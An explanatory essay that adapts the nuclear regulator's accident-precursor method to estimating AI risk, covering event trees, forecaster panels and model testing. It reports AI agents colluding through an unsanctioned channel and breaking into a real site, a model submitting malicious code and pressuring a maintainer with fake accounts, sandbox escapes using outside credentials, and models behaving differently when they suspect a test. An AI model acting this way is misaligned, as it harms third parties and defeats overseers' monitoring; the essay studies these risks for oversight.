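Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a programme that uses failures at power plants to estimate probabilities of core damage, meaning serious overheating of the reactor's fuel. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains that analysts identify, document and rank events by these probabilities.

The analysts start with a failure, such as a pump that did not start, and enter it into a computer model of the plant where it happened. They leave every other part with its usual chance of failing. The model then gives the probability that enough of the remaining safeguards would also have failed for the core to be damaged. If a fault lasted for some time, the analysts calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage over that period. The NRC counts the fault as a precursor if the increase was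 at least one in a million.

One precursor on the 2024 list is a 195-day oil leak from a failed gasket on an emergency diesel generator at the FitzPatrick plant in New York State. An example with invented probabilities shows why the duration matters. Suppose the plant loses outside power once every 30 years on average, so the chance of losing it during those 195 days is about 1.8 per cent. Suppose also that a loss of outside power leads to core damage one time in 50,000 if the generator works and one time in 2,000 if it doesn't.

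increase = 0.018 × (1/2,000 − 1/50,000) ≈ 9 in a million

If engineers had found the leak after 20 days, the increase would have been just under one in a million, and the fault would not have counted.

On 5 October 2024, a relief valve at the South Texas Project nuclear plant failed to open from the control room switch. NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2025) put the resulting increase in the probability of core damage at 3 in a million. The analysis took nearly eight months, which is slow for a warning but much faster than waiting for an accident.

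Changes in the rate of precursors can be detected much sooner than changes in the risk of catastrophe. An earlier NRC report counted 138 precursors in a decade. If the next decade had 107 or fewer, the fall would be statistically significant by the usual test. Detecting a halving of a 1 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe would take thousands of years.

But a falling count does not guarantee a falling risk, because the worst near misses account for much of the total risk and are also rare. The last "significant" precursor in that report, one with a probability of at least one in a thousand, dates from 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had several faults at once. If all 138 precursors had been as minor as the South Texas valve, their probabilities would add up to about 0.0004, less than half of Davis-Besse's probability.

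The NRC's analysts don't work for the plants, although operators can review their calculations. The NRC is less independent when it judges itself, because it also uses the programme to help ensure that it meets its own strategic safety objective. An operator could improve its record by failing to notice or report faults. A modest change in assumptions could have put the South Texas valve case below the threshold. If precursors became rarer, the NRC's inspections would be only one possible cause, along with better equipment and the closure of old reactors.

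### Near misses with AI

Several AI incidents look like precursors to catastrophes. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. Two staff from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

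The Decoder had reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, but after the investigation METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring software worked. Counting the break-in as one incident would leave out the agents' aim, even though it affects which safeguards might prevent a repeat.

Nobody has a calculation like the NRC's for this event. An analyst would need to know which safeguards still stood between the break-in and a catastrophe, and how likely each was to fail. Activity declined after many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, and METR does not know why they did. A safeguard worked if staff stopped them on purpose, but the world may have been lucky if the runs reached a time limit. One expert could reasonably put the conditional probability of catastrophe at one in ten thousand and another at one in a billion.

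AI failures are also harder to model than mechanical ones because an AI agent can try to get past the next safeguard. Some of these agents worked together to get around the test's checks, so if one safeguard fails, others could become more likely to fail.

A second event can be expressed as a rate because the number of test runs is known. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a task that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. AISI had enabled internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on generally released models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. According to AISI (2026), in the worst case the model submitted malicious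 code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but no real-world harm resulted.

Nine of 43 runs is 21 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be between about 11 and 35 per cent. The model was tested without its usual safeguards, so this rate is a poor guide to how often released models do such things. But another laboratory could repeat the test and compare the results.

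These events have already changed at least one official estimate of risk. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". It cited increased uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic gave only a verbal rating, whereas the NRC's programme, which exists to make this kind of revision, publishes a probability.

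A count of warning events, like a count of reported incidents, can rise because people look harder. The UK incident is on record only because a government institute ran the test. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation. A log would help with the denominator, but companies would still decide what to record.

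Investigators also depend on the companies' goodwill. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report on the break-in, though METR says nothing important was removed without an explanation in the text. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It admits it worried while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, but says it stands by its conclusions.

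### Multiplying the steps

The NRC's figures come from event trees, which start with an initiating event and branch at each safeguard according to whether it works. The probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities along its branch. In this invented example, a developer improves the safeguards on its AI model.

| Step on the way to an AI-assisted epidemic | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
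|---|---|---|
| Groups that seriously try, per year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that the model gives a group the help it needs | 20% | 2% |
| Chance that the group then succeeds in making a pathogen | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that the pathogen causes a large epidemic | 10% | 10% |
| Expected epidemics per year | 0.002 | 0.0002 |

With the old safeguards, the risk is about 0.2 per cent a year. If all four numbers in that column were three times too high, the risk would be about 0.0025 per cent, and if all four were three times too low, it would be about 16 per cent. Errors in different directions partly cancel out, so a range of about 0.02 to 1.8 per cent is more realistic. Even that range is too wide to show whether the risk is acceptable.

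The estimated effect of the safeguards is less sensitive to these errors, because the new safeguards cut the risk by 90 per cent whether two groups try each year or twenty. An event tree can therefore be more useful for judging a policy than for estimating the overall danger. But it can easily leave out how people respond. If half of the groups that the safeguards stop can get the same help from another company's model, the chance of a group getting help falls only to 11 per cent, and the risk falls by 45 per cent rather than 90.

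The multiplication also gives the wrong answer when safeguards tend to fail together. Two safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time would both fail 1 per cent of the time if the failures were unrelated. But if the same trick can defeat both, so that the second fails half the time when the first has failed, both fail 5 per cent of the time.

Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from long records of valves. Most steps in an AI event tree have no such records, so someone has to judge the odds, and that person often works for the developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its case on misalignment as eight linked claims, several of which give odds in words. One claim is that undetected severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in all contexts is "very unlikely". Another is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to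 be mitigated".

This resembles an event tree, but readers must choose their own numbers. A reader who takes the two phrases to mean 5 per cent and 60 per cent gets a 2 per cent chance of a misaligned model whose harm nobody would stop (0.05 × 0.4). A reader who takes them to mean 1 per cent and 70 per cent gets 0.3 per cent (0.01 × 0.3). Both readings fit the wording, but the first result is nearly seven times the second. Both results are upper limits on the risk of catastrophe, since such a model might never attempt anything catastrophic.

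Verbal claims have some advantages, since they don't imply precision that nobody has and critics can dispute them one by one. The report lists its own weak points, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but that review is hardly independent because Claude belongs to the family of models being assessed.

Outside reviewers can improve such a case. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated AI research in an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected that a survey of how staff used the models had too small a sample and provided little evidence about overall risk. METR also reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic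 had on 15 July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Asking forecasters what a policy would change

Experts outside the companies can also supply the probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced general forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They estimated the yearly risk for 2028, both as they expected things to go and under various scenarios. In one scenario, AI models gained several skills, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the median expert's answers.

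The institute also asked about safeguards on AI models and a legal duty on sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders. With such measures, the experts' estimates returned close to the baseline, according to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the study. The last column of the table converts the yearly risks into the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years.

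| Scenario | Median expert's yearly risk | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI gains the skills | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI gains the skills, with the safeguards in place | Close to 0.3% | About 3% |

The summary adds that models already have some of these skills. If the median expert is right, the world may be moving towards the situation in the second row, and the safeguards would prevent at least 1,200 expected deaths a year (1.2 per cent of 100,000).

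The experts predicted the risk both with and without the policy, so the gap between the last two rows is a direct estimate of the policy's effect, which no incident count provides. But a prediction that depends on a policy can mix its effect with the reasons for adopting it. A forecaster who thinks governments will impose screening only after a terrifying near miss may give a high risk for a world with screening, even though screening lowers the risk. Questions can reduce this problem by asking people to hold everything else constant, but that is hard to do in one's head.

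The median also hides disagreement. If 36 of 46 experts said 0.3 per cent and the other 10 said 5 per cent, the median would be 0.3 per cent and the mean 1.3 per cent. A government that cares about expected deaths should take the ten higher estimates into account, unless it has reason to think those experts are worse forecasters.

The main difficulty is finding out who forecasts well, because ten years without an epidemic would be only weak evidence for a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent over one of 1.5 per cent. Researchers can instead score the same forecasters on questions whose answers will be known sooner.

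The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts with the result of a randomised trial, run by Active Site, that tested how much access to AI models improved people's practical laboratory skills. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions, came closer to the result than experts in biosecurity or virology. That is a reason to hesitate before relying on the specialists' median forecast, though this is only one trial, and predicting a laboratory result is a different skill from predicting an epidemic.

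After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of an outbreak in 2028. Once participants had also seen one another's forecasts, the range of their risk estimates narrowed noticeably. Better evidence may have resolved some disagreements, but people also tend to move towards a group's answers after seeing them.

The forecasters also said that if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful, they would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double. The trial's result could therefore serve as a surrogate for that risk, but nobody can test the forecasters' conversion rate against outcomes, because there have been too few large human-caused epidemics.

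Forecasters don't usually work for the institution whose policy they judge, which makes them more independent than a company's risk team. But some biosecurity specialists may favour measures that their own field has long proposed, and an institution could influence the answer by choosing the panel or the wording. For example, "mandatory screening" probably sounds like screening that works, but a real law may have few inspectors, and small suppliers may be able to ignore it. A government could ask the same panel again after two years of enforcement, and any rise in the forecast would be a warning that the law was weaker in practice than on paper.

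### Testing models and safeguards

Laboratories can also measure dangerous behaviour directly. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed computing environment that keeps an AI agent away from other systems, and recorded how often its models used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

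A fall of more than 90 per cent within one family of models is a bigger change than incident statistics are likely to show for years. The cause is less clear. Anthropic may have improved its training because of its own safety policy, the publicity about the UK incident, or customers who don't want agents using other people's passwords. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, scored 3.3 per cent in the test, so the new model was not the first to reach this level.

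A developer can also train its models, deliberately or not, on situations that resemble the test. The score then improves more than the behaviour does, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Outsiders can limit this by writing new scenarios and keeping them secret, but they need access to the model, which the developer controls. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly left the UK institute out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The institute did test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

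Even an accurate test result needs a threshold at which the developer must act. In a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participating teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days with Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its next threshold for biological risk.

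Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's published test results, agrees with that judgement but asks how high the number would have had to be to change it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, usually well. But unless a company fixes a number in advance, it can describe almost any result as low risk, and outsiders can't show that it has broken a commitment.

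### When the model recognises the test

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test by the UK institute, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score understates how often it would misbehave in real use.

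Anthropic's researchers used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases in which it treated a situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. They found this in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic published little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

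The missing information could matter a great deal. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 31 of 1,000 scenarios and, as an extreme assumption, never does so when awareness of a test affects its choices. If awareness affects 43 per cent of scenarios, all 31 violations come from the other 570, and the rate in real use would be 5.4 per cent. If awareness affects 96 per cent, they come from the other 40, and the rate would be 78 per cent. The true rate is probably much closer to the lower figure, because a model that merely considers the possibility of a test may behave no differently, but the score alone can't rule out the higher one.

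Suspecting that it is in a simulation can also make a model behave worse. Researchers at the UK institute recreated the July incident in simulations (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The team found similar results in other companies' models.

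Anyone who discounted the bad behaviour because the model thought nothing was real would have excused an attack on real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't help when the model behaves well because it suspects a test.

One remedy is to monitor models in ordinary use, where there is no test for them to recognise. Developers can use one AI model to read another's actions and written reasoning, and count the violations per million tasks. AISI's pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, so the count could fall because the monitors miss more violations.

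### Evidence that only the evaluator sees

The best evidence about risk may be inside AI companies, where outsiders can see it only on the companies' terms. The clearest example so far is METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this speedup.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined set of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They guessed that AI accounted for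 about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers advance faster. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. It also reported that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

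Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. They have some reason to, since METR took no payment and disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the work. They also have reason for caution, since METR has said it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. Anthropic's stated reason also has some merit. If faster progress is dangerous, publishing how to achieve it could raise the risk that the assessment was meant to measure.

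Deep access made a difference to METR's findings. Anthropic's September system card for Mythos 5.1 said the model's contribution to the company's research was in line with current trends, and reported that METR's outside testing was consistent with this. Two months later, with access to internal data, METR estimated that the speed of progress had roughly doubled. The two statements are compatible if the trend had already steepened by September, but a reader of the system card would not have expected the later figure. METR's pre-release test of Mythos 5.2 also relied mainly on limited access, and METR (2026) refers readers to the deeper assessment for its broader view.

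On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it had relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The timing suggests that METR's assessment may have influenced the decision. Checking this would require Anthropic's internal records from before METR reported, which are also confidential.

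Letting more people see the evidence under secrecy rules could reduce the reliance on trust. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that the US Congress should ask for the full report and subpoena Anthropic to get it. Legislators could have their own experts check whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence, though leaks would become more likely as more people read it. A government could also require companies to publish the withheld evidence after, say, three years. This would address Anthropic's concern, because details of how it trained models in 2026 will be much less useful to competitors in 2029. Outsiders could then check METR's estimate, but too late to affect decisions about the models it covered.
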